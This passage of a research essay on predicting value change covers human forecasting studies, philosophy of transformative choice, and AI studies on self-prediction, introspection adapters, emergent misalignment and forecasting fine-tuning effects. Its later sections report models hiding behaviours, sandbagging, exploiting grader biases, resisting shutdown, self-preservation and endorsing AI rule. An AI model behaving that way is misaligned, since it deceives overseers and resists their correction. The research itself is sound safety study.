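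Molouki and colleagues also looked at whether students could predict the direction of their changes, and the students did badly. Most expected to improve, but about half improved and half declined, by similar amounts. In the first study, students whose personality ratings fell had predicted a rise of 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, but their ratings fell by 12.3 on average. Those whose ratings rose had predicted a gain of 7.7 points and gained 13.1. The students had some idea of where they were heading, because the improvers predicted larger gains than the decliners did. But the two groups' forecasts differed by only about 4 points, while their outcomes differed by about 25.

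The results for values followed the same pattern, but "improvement" is an odd idea when applied to values. The researchers counted a value as improved if the student rated it as more important, because a separate group of people had said they would be pleased by such a change. A student who came to care more about power had therefore improved. A student who came to care less about power and more about other people, by the same amount, showed no net change, even though her values had changed noticeably.

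A dispute about life satisfaction shows that findings about how well people predict change depend heavily on whether one measures its size or its direction. Life satisfaction is not a value, but the data on it are unusually good. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used ratings from 2,390 American adults over about eighteen years. They found that 36% had expected too little change, 26% had expected too much, and 38% had been accurate. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed data from the same survey and concluded that people do underestimate change.

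Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, then showed that both results can hold. People underestimated how much their life satisfaction would change in either direction, predicting an average of 0.82 points on a scale from 0 to 10 when the actual change was 0.97. When direction was taken into account, their predictions were 0.26 points too optimistic. People in their seventies instead expected too much decline.

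The original surveys are evidence only about the size of a change, because their analysis discarded its direction. The later studies suggest that people also predict direction poorly, and that young people in particular expect too much improvement. There is less evidence about whether people foresee any change at all. In Harris and Busseri's data, most people who expected too little change had expected none.

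The gap between remembered and expected change does not appear everywhere. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports that British participants expected their basic values to change less than they remembered them changing, while Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered. The British participants also felt further away from their past selves, which may have made them assume they had changed more.

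People who expect to change less in the future than they did in the past can be right. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults under 41 thought they had become more open to experience over the past ten years and expected to stay as they were. Openness develops roughly this way, rising until adolescence and then leveling off. When people do underestimate how much they will change, poor self-knowledge may be only part of the reason. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* finds that people underestimate how much personality changes in general, so they might underestimate it in themselves for the same reason.

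### The vampire's bite

All these studies assume that people can at least describe the future on a scale they already understand. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that they can't do this for some changes. She imagines that you have the chance to become a vampire, painlessly and permanently. Your friends have already done it, and they tell you that they love their new lives but that you can't understand what being a vampire is like while you are still human.

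Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. It can teach her something she could not have learned without it, as tasting a durian for the first time does, or it can change what she cares about most. Becoming a vampire would do both, and Paul thinks having a first child often does too.

Her argument can be set out in six steps:

1. To choose by expected value, you must give each possible outcome a value, multiply it by its probability and add up the results.
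2. When you choose how to live, much of an outcome's value depends on what living that way would be like for you.
3. You can't know what it is like to be a vampire until you are one.
4. So you can't give that outcome a value beforehand.
5. Becoming a vampire would also change your values. Even if you knew what it was like, you would have to decide whether to judge it by your human values or your vampire values, and the theory of expected value doesn't tell you which to use.
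6. So you can't make this choice rationally by expected value.

Someone might turn down the offer to become a vampire because she thinks it's wrong to live on blood, and she wouldn't need to know what being a vampire feels like to decide this. Paul sets such cases aside and considers choices in which either option is morally permissible.

The obvious reply to step 4 is that you can ask people who have already become vampires. You only need to know how good the life would be for you, and you can estimate that from their reports without knowing what the life is like. Suppose that 80 out of 100 converts rate their new lives at 9 out of 10, and the other 20 rate them at 3. If you have no reason to think you are unusual, the expected value of converting is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8, which you can compare with the value of staying human. On this view, how much you will enjoy being a vampire is one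 more fact you are unsure about.

Paul answers that the figures describe a group, and you need to know whether you would be one of the 80 or one of the 20. You may have no way to find out, because the traits that decide it may become apparent only afterwards. She also objects that relying on the figures means treating your own hopes as irrelevant to a decision about your own life. Her example is a woman who has always wanted a child but decides against it purely because surveys find that parents are less satisfied with their lives.

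The first part of this answer is not very convincing. Patients often choose an operation without knowing whether it will work for them, and expected value is meant for that kind of uncertainty. The second part is stronger, but it is an objection to living by statistics and doesn't show that the statistics are wrong. A person may be able to predict quite well how satisfied she would be with a life she can't imagine. Given how badly the students predicted their own direction, other people's experience may even be the better guide.

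Testimony does not help with step 5, however, because the vampires are judging by vampire values. If the bite made people content with whatever happened to them, every convert would recommend it, but a human would still have good reason to refuse. Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to discover who you would become, which you can answer with the values you have now.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

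In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew offers a way to deal with step 5. He treats a person like a committee whose members disagree. Her past, present and future selves each put a value on every option. She gives each self a weight and chooses the option with the highest weighted average.

Take a violinist who is wondering whether to leave her orchestra and become a doctor. At 20 she cared about almost nothing except music. She still prefers music, but less strongly. If she retrains, she will probably come to love medicine, and if she stays, she will probably grow a little tired of the orchestra. The table gives each self's rating out of 10, followed by the weighted averages. The first weighting gives 20% to her past self, 60% to her present self and 20% to her future self. The second gives them 10%, 30% and 60%.

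| Option | Past self | Present self | Future self | Average, mostly present | Average, mostly future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the orchestra | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Become a doctor | 2 | 5 | 9 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

She should stay by the first weighting and retrain by the second, although she expects exactly the same changes in both cases.

The method also shows how a bad forecast would affect her decision. Suppose she assumes that her values won't change. Her future self's ratings are then the same as her present ones, 7 for staying and 5 for retraining. Even with the second weighting, which gives her future self most of the weight, the result depends mostly on her present values. Staying scores 7.2 and retraining 4.7, so she stays.

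An uncertain forecast can still be useful. If she has an 80% chance of rating medicine at 9 and a 20% chance of rating it at 3, her future self's expected rating is 7.8. With the second weighting, retraining then scores 6.4, slightly less than staying, so a 20% risk of disliking medicine is enough to change the decision.

It is much harder to say where the weights should come from. One might give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, or none to a later self who has betrayed one's ideals, as Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman fears his later self will. A past self arguably has a claim too, even though she can no longer be disappointed. A violinist, for example, makes her living from the skills her younger self spent years practising. Pettigrew doesn't claim that one set of weights is correct for everyone.

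The ratings also have to be on a common scale. If the doctor she would become is more enthusiastic about everything, her 9 may be worth no more than the violinist's 7. Economists have the same problem when they compare how much two people gain from something.

The future column in the table describes two different women, one who stayed and one who left. An option can therefore score highest because it produces someone who is easy to please, and the contented vampires would score very well for this reason. One could give such a self less weight, but only after deciding that her contentment shouldn't count for much, which is what the weights were supposed to determine.

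### Values one only partly grasps

Paul's vampire and the violinist each make a single choice, and their new values follow from it. The philosopher Agnes Callard writes about people who work for years to acquire a value. *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book on aspiration (Callard, 2018), adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson that seems to make this impossible.

Suppose a woman values her health, learns that running is good for it and comes to value running. She has changed her habits, but she has only worked out what her old values required. Now suppose instead that she wakes from an accident with a passion for running unconnected to anything she cared about before. That value is new, but she didn't create it. Strawson's dilemma is that every new value seems to be like one of these. Either it follows from the old values and nothing new has been made, or it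 doesn't and the change is not her own doing.

Approving of a value doesn't resolve the dilemma. A woman may conclude that, as a feminist, she ought to care about a certain kind of political activism, and still not care about it. Callard points out that she has changed her mind about what she should value and now has to do something about it. If she does, she faces the same dilemma, because her reasons for changing came from values she already had.

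Callard restates the dilemma as two requirements. Continuity requires that one self's standards depend on the other's, so that the change isn't random. Novelty requires that the later self have some value that doesn't depend on the earlier self's values. These conflict only if the earlier self sets the standard for the later one. Callard proposes that the later self can set the standard instead, with the earlier self trying to live up to it. She calls this aspiration.

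Callard's example is someone who wants to learn to love classical music. She has heard enough to suspect that it is valuable, but at concerts she pinches herself to stay awake. She arranges to go with a friend so that she can't slip off to the cinema, and works to please her teacher. Someone who already loved music would need none of this. Callard thinks the learner's behaviour makes sense only as an early, clumsy version of the love of music she is trying to acquire, so the person she is trying to become sets the standard by which she succeeds or fails.

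On Callard's account, the student's present desires cause her later ones, and only the standard for judging those desires comes from her later self. Callard therefore denies that the future causes the past.

A follower of Strawson could still ask where the student's first interest came from. Perhaps a friend happened to take her to a good concert, which was luck, and she then kept going because of values she already had, such as curiosity and hard work. Callard accepts that chance may start the process, as when someone who finds himself in Osaka develops a taste for good food merely because he is surrounded by it. But she doubts that luck and old values can explain the years of effort that turn this taste into a passion, particularly when the effort takes him away from things he already cares about.

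Callard also argues that this kind of self-creation must be possible because people do it. That won't persuade Strawson, who denies that they do. If the student gives up after two years and never comes to love music, the self who was supposed to set the standard never exists. Callard would then have to say that the student was guided by someone she merely hoped to become, which makes that person's authority less clear.

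If Callard is right, people can't fully predict some of the changes they deliberately make in themselves. Someone planning an entertaining evening knows what she is after and can decide later whether it should be quiet or exciting. But a music student who is trying to care more about music doesn't yet know what there is to love in it, and can't even be sure that she wants to love it. She can forecast the direction of the change, but not what caring about music will amount to.

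A music student's teacher may forecast her future love of music much better than she can. After thirty years of teaching, he may know which students will come to love music and what they will hear in it. Her new value would still be new, because he would be predicting it from other students' lives, not from what she cares about now. She relies on him because she can't yet tell whether she is listening well. Her own forecast improves as she learns, but it is complete only once she has the value.

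## Neural networks and language models trained to predict themselves

Researchers can train a neural network to predict itself, train a second model on the same records to predict that network, and compare their accuracy. They can also measure how learning to predict itself changed the network. In contrast, a music teacher may predict his student better than she can predict herself, but nobody can rerun her life to check, or measure how much trying to predict herself changes her.

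### Networks that report their own activations

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave simple classifiers an extra task. As data pass through a network, each artificial neuron produces a number, its activation. These networks had to classify an input and also output the activations of some of their own inner layers. Training minimised the sum of two errors:

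L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n) Σ (âᵢ − aᵢ)².

L_c is the classification error, n is the number of activations, aᵢ is an actual activation and âᵢ is the network's prediction of it. The weights w_c and w_s set how much each task counts. Both âᵢ and aᵢ depend on the network's parameters, so training can reduce the prediction error either by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict.

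The researchers trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, sort small colour photographs and tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. They then removed the outputs for self-prediction, so that all the networks they compared had the same structure, and measured complexity in two ways. One measure was the spread of the weights in the final layer, because a layer with many weights near zero is barely affected by some of its inputs. The other was the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses and is low if many parameters can vary without making the network's answers worse.

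Both measures fell on all three tasks, and the second generally fell further as w_s increased. Accuracy usually stayed about the same and rose slightly on the film reviews. But when self-prediction counted most heavily, the smallest digit networks no longer learned to recognise digits properly.

Some of these results are prediction only in a loose sense. In the digit networks, the final layer receives the same activations it has to report, so it can succeed by learning to copy them. A simpler network also does not necessarily have fewer goals. One hospital scheduler could use fewer effective parameters and still have separate goals for filling shifts and providing free days, while another might need many parameters to pursue a single goal. Still, the experiments show that a system can become more accurate about itself partly by changing itself.

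### Whose behaviour a self-description fits

In 2024, Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models could on simple questions, such as what the second word of a reply would be, but not on harder tasks.

Blandfort and Pawar studied broader tendencies using nine existing tests of behaviour, each with many conditions. In the test of giving in to users, for example, the conditions are academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each. They then compared these rates with predictions from several sources.

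| Who predicts | Information available | Correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | A description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, as outside analyst | The same record | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
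| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | The exact test questions | 0.35 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. When the models were given the exact questions, their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. Averaging the measured behaviour of the other models instead gave a correlation of 0.53.

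These figures would mean little if all models behaved alike, because an accurate self-description would then fit any model. Models do behave nearly alike on the test of factual knowledge, where most do poorly on the same subjects. But in some tests of AI agents carrying out tasks, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation is specific to the model. The models' self-descriptions were no more accurate on those tests.

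When asked about "you" rather than AI agents in general, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower on the tests where a high rate is harmful. One possible explanation is that they know their own tendencies and conceal them. Blandfort and Pawar tried a form of question that lets a model admit to a behaviour without revealing which one. They found no hidden knowledge, but concede that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

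Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used. Llama-3.3-70B, a model with public weights, learned to predict properties of its next reply with 73.6% accuracy, up from 45.8%. Its descriptions of its broader tendencies hardly improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest an untested explanation. The network computes its next reply while reading the prompt, so training only has to connect that computation to a report. A tendency across many situations doesn't appear in any single computation, so there is nothing comparable to connect. If they are right, this training would probably do little for the scheduler, because caring about free days is a tendency across many situations.

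### Asking what would change an answer

A researcher can test a narrower kind of self-knowledge by asking a model whether a change to a prompt would change its answer, and then making the change. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of nine tasks, many of this kind. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to an arithmetic problem. Both predicted that inserting a short misleading statement would make no difference, but when the researchers inserted it, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten.

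Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake on a problem about a jigsaw puzzle: it overstated how much an instruction affected its answer. The prompt included an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation gave, which the model never followed. Yet when Zeng and colleagues asked which part of the prompt had affected its answer most, it picked that instruction.

The benchmark subtracts the score of a "dummy" predictor, which uses only how often each outcome occurs, from each model's score. If a model's answer changes in 5% of cases, the dummy scores 0.95, so even a model that predicted itself perfectly would beat it by only 0.05. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, beat the dummy by an average of 0.147. Zeng and colleagues compare this with a maximum of 1, which makes the models look worse than they are.

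They then rewarded three smaller models for correct self-predictions, and all three improved on material left out of the training. But inside knowledge doesn't seem to explain the gains. On one task, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama did. Another pair of models, however, did show an advantage in predicting themselves.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for questions in ordinary conversations. Their system samples a model's responses and picks out something unexpected, and an AI agent then edits the prompt until it finds a cause. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". These experiments produce questions with known answers, such as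 "Would renaming the parameters change your description?"

After training on about 37,000 of these questions, Qwen3-8B could also judge whether a user's stated opinion had influenced its verdict on a moral dispute, a kind of question the training did not include. Before training, it always said that the opinion had influenced it. Afterwards, it said so in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made a difference and in 9% of those where it hadn't. A model roughly fifty times larger improved much less. It always said no before similar training, and afterwards it detected only 11% of the cases where the opinion had made a difference.

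Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether models have inside knowledge of their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples of Qwen's behaviour, then trained both on examples of Llama's. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. An earlier study by Li and colleagues had found that the same two models did have an advantage in predicting themselves on narrower questions. Karvonen and colleagues think the effect may be fragile, or that models may need more data for it to appear on a wide range of questions.

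### Introspection adapters

Questions about a particular edit are useful only to someone who already suspects a cause. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, wanted models to report habits that nobody had thought to ask about. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune many copies of a base model M, giving each copy Mᵢ a known behaviour, such as introducing errors only when someone asks it to fix spelling.
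2. Write a description bᵢ of each behaviour.
3. Train one small add-on, the introspection adapter, so that every Mᵢ answers general questions about itself with bᵢ when the adapter is attached.
4. Attach the adapter to another fine-tuned copy of M, whose behaviour is unknown, and ask it the same questions.

A further round of training favours accurate reports over invented ones.

The researchers tried the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that other researchers had given hidden behaviours and trained not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. For 50 of the 56 models, the adapter produced a correct description at least once.

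The adapter works less well on habits that the base model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours, which the adapter reported in 22% and 26% of its answers when they were introduced after its training, but in 8% and 10% when the base model already had them. A scheduler's oldest values might therefore be the hardest for it to report. The adapter also gives false alarms. It reported deliberate underperformance in 15.8% of answers from models without that behaviour, compared with 33% from two models that had it.

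Another test used a model trained to exploit 52 biases in the program that graded it. With the adapter attached, the model admitted to exploiting 16 of them, up from 2 without it. But it never stated its aim, which was to get high scores from the grader. A model may thus report many of its habits accurately without reporting the goal they serve.

### A target that moves

Removing an introspection adapter after questioning leaves the model it described unchanged. But if the model that stays in use is itself trained to predict its own behaviour, the training changes the behaviour it is learning to predict.

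Blandfort and Pawar, whose fine-tuned models had this problem, express it as a repeated procedure:

G(M) = finetune(M₀, behaviour(M)).

M₀ is the original model. Applying G to a model M means recording how M behaves and fine-tuning a fresh copy of M₀ to predict those records. The first round produces M₁ = G(M₀), which has learned to predict M₀ but may behave differently from it. The second round produces M₂ = G(M₁), which has learned to predict M₁, and so on.

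A fixed point is a model M* for which G(M*) = M*, meaning that training on records of its behaviour gives back the same model. The records are therefore still true after training. For self-prediction, some parameters can differ as long as the behaviour stays the same. The model must also have learned the records well, which a fixed point doesn't guarantee.

Suppose a model's behaviour is described by a single number x, the percentage of correct answers it abandons when a user objects. The original model abandons 60%. Let f(x) be the percentage for a copy trained on records showing x, and suppose each copy learns its records perfectly. In the first example, records of giving in make the trained copy firmer, with f(x) = 60 − 0.5x. In the second example, the effect is stronger, with f(x) = 100 − 1.5x and negative values counted as 0.

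| Round | First example: predicts | First example: does | Second example: predicts | Second example: does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | 10 | 85 |
| 3 | 45 | 37.5 | 85 | 0 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 41.25 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 41.25 | 39.4 | 100 | 0 |

Both examples have a fixed point at 40, since a model trained on records showing 40% would abandon 40%. In the first example, each round halves the distance from 40, so the prediction error approaches zero. In the second, each round multiplies the distance by 1.5 until the model alternates between always giving in and never giving in, and each time it predicts the opposite of what it does.

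The second example would converge with smaller steps. If each round trains on the average of the previous records and the newly measured behaviour, the records run 60, 35, 41.25, 39.7 and settle at 40. But some models might have no fixed point. If a copy abandons 80% of its answers after training on any figure below 50, and 20% after any other figure, no record correctly describes the model trained on it. A fixed point can be missing only if f has a sudden jump, because a continuous f from the range 0–100 to itself always has one.

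At the other extreme, a model might conform to whatever its records showed. It would always predict itself correctly, but whoever wrote the records would have chosen its behaviour.

Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round, so their results can't tell us whether real models converge. They measured each model's bias towards answering yes, meaning how much more often it endorsed a behaviour when endorsing it required a "yes" than when it required a "no". They chose this bias because it differs widely between models. The table shows results for 40 question categories left out of training. The last three columns are correlations between a model's predictions and measured behaviour.

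| Model | Average change in bias | Before training: own behaviour | After training: new behaviour | After training: old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.269 | 0.463 | 0.934 | 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.117 | 0.762 | 0.851 | 0.949 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.051 | 0.761 | 0.949 | 0.942 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.042 | −0.173 | 0.719 | 0.713 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves. The last two figures are further apart for models whose behaviour changed more. Qwen ended up describing its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, while Gemma came close to a fixed point in one round. DeepSeek's behaviour changed least, but its predictions were still often wrong and were the least accurate of the four.

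Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama partly describes the model it used to be, but the figures they print suggest the opposite. They also describe the figure for its new behaviour, printed as 0.934, as a conservative estimate based on a small sample. That description fits the other figure, 0.736, better, so the two may have been swapped.

### Holding the behaviour still

One remedy is to penalise a model during training for any change in its ordinary behaviour. In the toy examples, this would flatten f, so a trained copy would abandon about 60% of its answers whatever the records showed. The original records would therefore stay almost true.

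Karvonen and colleagues tried such a penalty on Qwen3-8B. The model's ordinary behaviour hardly changed, but its predictions were no better than without the penalty. Zeng and colleagues instead updated the records during training, which also made no significant difference. In both studies, something other than the change in the models' behaviour during training seems to have limited their accuracy.

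*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) also used the penalty when training Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a certain cue, such as a hint in a multiple-choice question. All the training examples described the original model's behaviour. The penalty kept the model's behaviour close to the original, but some answers still changed. In those cases, surprisingly, the model's explanations usually fitted its new behaviour rather than the behaviour in its training examples. This happened 79% of the time with hints, 82% with moral judgments and 63% with refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better.

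Guo and colleagues think the model learns to reuse the computation behind its answer when it explains that answer. They transplanted activations from one prompt into another and measured how this affected the answer and the explanation. The transplants mostly changed both in the same places, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty.

Guo and colleagues propose that this coupling needs training examples that mostly agree with the model's current behaviour. When they replaced some of the examples with random errors, the effect appeared at 70% agreement but not at 60%. However, it also appeared when they trained Qwen on examples of Llama's behaviour, even though the two models' examples agreed only 53% of the time. Random errors may disrupt the effect more than another model's consistent behaviour does. They also report that varying the speed of training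 produced evidence against their hypothesis, so the conditions for the effect are still unclear.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to explain its answers to ordinary questions and, at the same time, to give particular answers to nonsense questions. The model then correctly explained 90.5% of its answers to the nonsense questions, although it had never seen an explanation for any of them. A scheduler with this ability might be able to describe some habits it gained from retraining, but only after the retraining.

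## Language models asked how fine-tuning would change them

A model deciding whether to retrain itself needs to forecast how retraining would change it, because a description made afterward comes too late to inform the decision. Researchers have asked language models for such forecasts, which they can check by fine-tuning and testing a copy of the model.

### Insecure code

Much of this work responds to one unexpected result. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. When they then asked the model eight selected questions on other subjects, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some gave dangerous advice, for instance, or supported AI rule over humans. The original model gave almost no such answers. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

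The researchers also fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code, presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats this as the control that defines the phenomenon, because the two sets of examples were nearly identical but implied different intentions. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the request included a certain trigger. The resulting model was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so tests without it would have missed the change.

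The effect is also sensitive to details that seem unrelated to morality. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after very few good examples, but most of that recovery depended on the length of the responses in the training data. Models trained on different data may also misbehave in different ways, and a single misalignment rate can hide these differences. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately.

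In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) say that Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident, but argue that it was predictable. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they recorded models' activations on various test prompts and on the prompts in the harmful training data. They then measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the test prompts that were closer to that average. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.) Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned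 a model's answers would be afterwards.

Li and colleagues' predictions are weaker than they sound. They compared averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the best layer's result for each model. They also started from data that researchers already knew to be harmful, so their method predicts where the damage will be worst but not whether a new dataset will cause any.

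Researchers still disagree about why the damage spreads. On one account, the model already contains a sort of villainous character, and training on insecure code brings it out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this with experiments on a small set of directions in the model's activations. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model raised the rate as high as 45.4%. Li and colleagues reply that no single direction explains every case. In one model, the directions they extracted after training on bad medical advice and after training on insecure code were almost unrelated. A forecaster has to judge whether the data will bring out the character if the first account is right, but has to know how closely each future situation resembles the training data if Li and colleagues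 are right.

### Testing researchers' foresight

In a similar case outside the laboratory, Anthropic found that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills had made it more dishonest. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, cite this as one reason they wanted many more examples to study. They built a system that searches for ordinary-looking training sets of about 150 exchanges that bring out one of eight behaviours. A model trained on one such set, made up of everyday questions unrelated to distress, responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

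Ye and colleagues then showed some of these sets to machine learning researchers and asked which behaviour each would bring out. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most sets bring out several of the eight behaviours and any of them counted as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, but it often answered "resisting shutdown". Because 67% of the sets induce that behaviour, always giving that answer would have beaten the researchers' score. If only the behaviour the search had aimed for counts as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing.

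The search favoured datasets whose effects other AI models had failed to predict, so people may predict effects better on ordinary data. Still, a self-modifying agent could not assume that a human expert it consulted would notice a problem in its training data.

### Twenty-four traits and four ways to raise them

Hunter and colleagues put the question to the models that were about to change. They chose 24 traits, including power-seeking, cooperation, care for the user and a taste for risk, and they raised one trait at a time in Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. (A base version is the model before its developers train it to act as an assistant.) They had four ways of doing this, though not every model could take all four:

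- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction to show the trait
- eight example answers placed in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning, with the score for the trait as the reward.

After each change they measured all the other traits as well. They define the spillover from trait A to trait B as

S(A → B) = (L_after − L_before) / σ.

Here L is the average of ln(q / (1 − q)) over the test questions for B, where q is the judge's score for an answer, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. σ is the standard deviation of these values, so a spillover of 1 means that B rose by one standard deviation. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise in the judge's score from 50 to 58 out of 100 adds about 0.3 to L, while a rise from 90 to 98 adds about 1.5. This is useful for a trait such as obeying harmful requests, where the difference between rarely and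 almost never is important but would barely change a plain average.

Spillover into other traits was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the target trait. Alarmingly, fine-tuning on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. Fine-tuning models to claim that they are sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10.

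Hunter and colleagues asked each model in three ways which direction its other traits would move. They asked the model directly, asked it to think first about a theory of how fine-tuning selects a character, or replaced the name of the trait with five of the training examples. They averaged the answers to get the 60% accuracy mentioned earlier, slightly below Claude Opus 5.5's 64%.

The forecasts look worse by rank correlation, which also takes the size of the changes into account. It was 0.23 for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.25 for the base version and 0.24 for Nemotron, a model more than ten times as large as the other two. Claude's best forecasts reached about 0.35. Claude did as well without a theory of generalization as with any that the researchers supplied.

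Models did even worse in a second test. For *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a given failure, such as deception or flattery, clearly more common. They scored forecasts by how often a case where the failure increased was given a higher probability than a case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when forecasting changes in other models, and models forecasting their own changes scored below 0.5. The five models in this test included two of Hunter and colleagues' models, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron. Their slight success in the first study may not carry over to rarer and more harmful changes, which occurred in about 22% of the test cases.

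Models that fine-tuning has made broadly harmful tend to rate themselves as more harmful afterwards, so some of the difficulty seems to lie in predicting the change. A model may still try to do so, and researchers have seen one that expected to be retrained reason about what the training would do to its values.

### Why a trial run beats an opinion

Hunter and colleagues compared these forecasts with several other ways of predicting what fine-tuning would do. The table's rows cover slightly different sets of runs, so small differences between rows mean little.

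| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with the spillover from fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Assuming that A affects B as much as B affects A | 0.18 |
| The model's own forecast | about 0.24 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuning the same model on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecast | about 0.35 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| System prompts on the same model | 0.58 |
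| The average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning other models on the same data | 0.71 |

The best predictions came from doing a similar fine-tuning run and measuring the result. A model given only the names of two traits can only judge whether those traits usually go together, and human psychology suggests that a more cooperative character will also be kinder. But example answers written to show cooperation also have a tone, a length and a degree of confidence, and a model trained on them learns from all of these. A second model trained on the same answers learns from the same incidental features, whether or not anyone has noticed them.

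Some of those lessons reflect the traits of whoever wrote the examples. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on answers from three other models that were not written to show any particular trait. When Qwen wrote the answers, Llama's traits moved strongly towards Qwen's (a correlation of 0.90), but when Nemotron wrote them, the resemblance was no better than chance. It would therefore help the hospital scheduler to know who wrote its few thousand long-range plans and how that planner viewed free days.

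A trial run also has an advantage that has little to do with foresight. The researchers used the same test questions and judge for the trial and the real run, so any oddity in the questions appears in both. A model forecasting without a trial run has to predict those oddities as well.

Side effects often carry over from one model to another. Ye and colleagues found their datasets with a single small model, and 72% of them had the same effect on all five of the other models they tried. Trial runs on another model would be most useful for effects that the AI judges miss, but they are less reliable for those effects. The effect carried over to all five models for 84% of the datasets whose effects the judges had predicted, but for only 53% of those that every judge had missed.

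If the scheduler has no similar model to experiment on, it could instruct itself to plan like the examples and see what happens to its rosters. This leaves its parameters unchanged. The method has to suit the model, though. Example answers in the prompt predicted the effects of fine-tuning well for the base version of Qwen (0.67) but poorly for the finished assistant (0.16).

### The drift under every lesson

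One good predictor in the table, average drift, does not depend on which trait is being trained. Hunter and colleagues calculated it by averaging the change in a trait over all the fine-tuning runs that had targeted something else. When they predicted a new run, they left that run out of the average, and average drift did as well as the system prompts.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B lowered its care for the user by 0.99 on average, whatever the researchers were trying to teach. Compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.56, and the tendency to claim sentience by 0.72. Across the 24 traits, the drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the assistant and its base version, or 0.72 after the researchers allowed for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. They suggest that almost any fine-tuning may undo part of the character the developers trained into the model.

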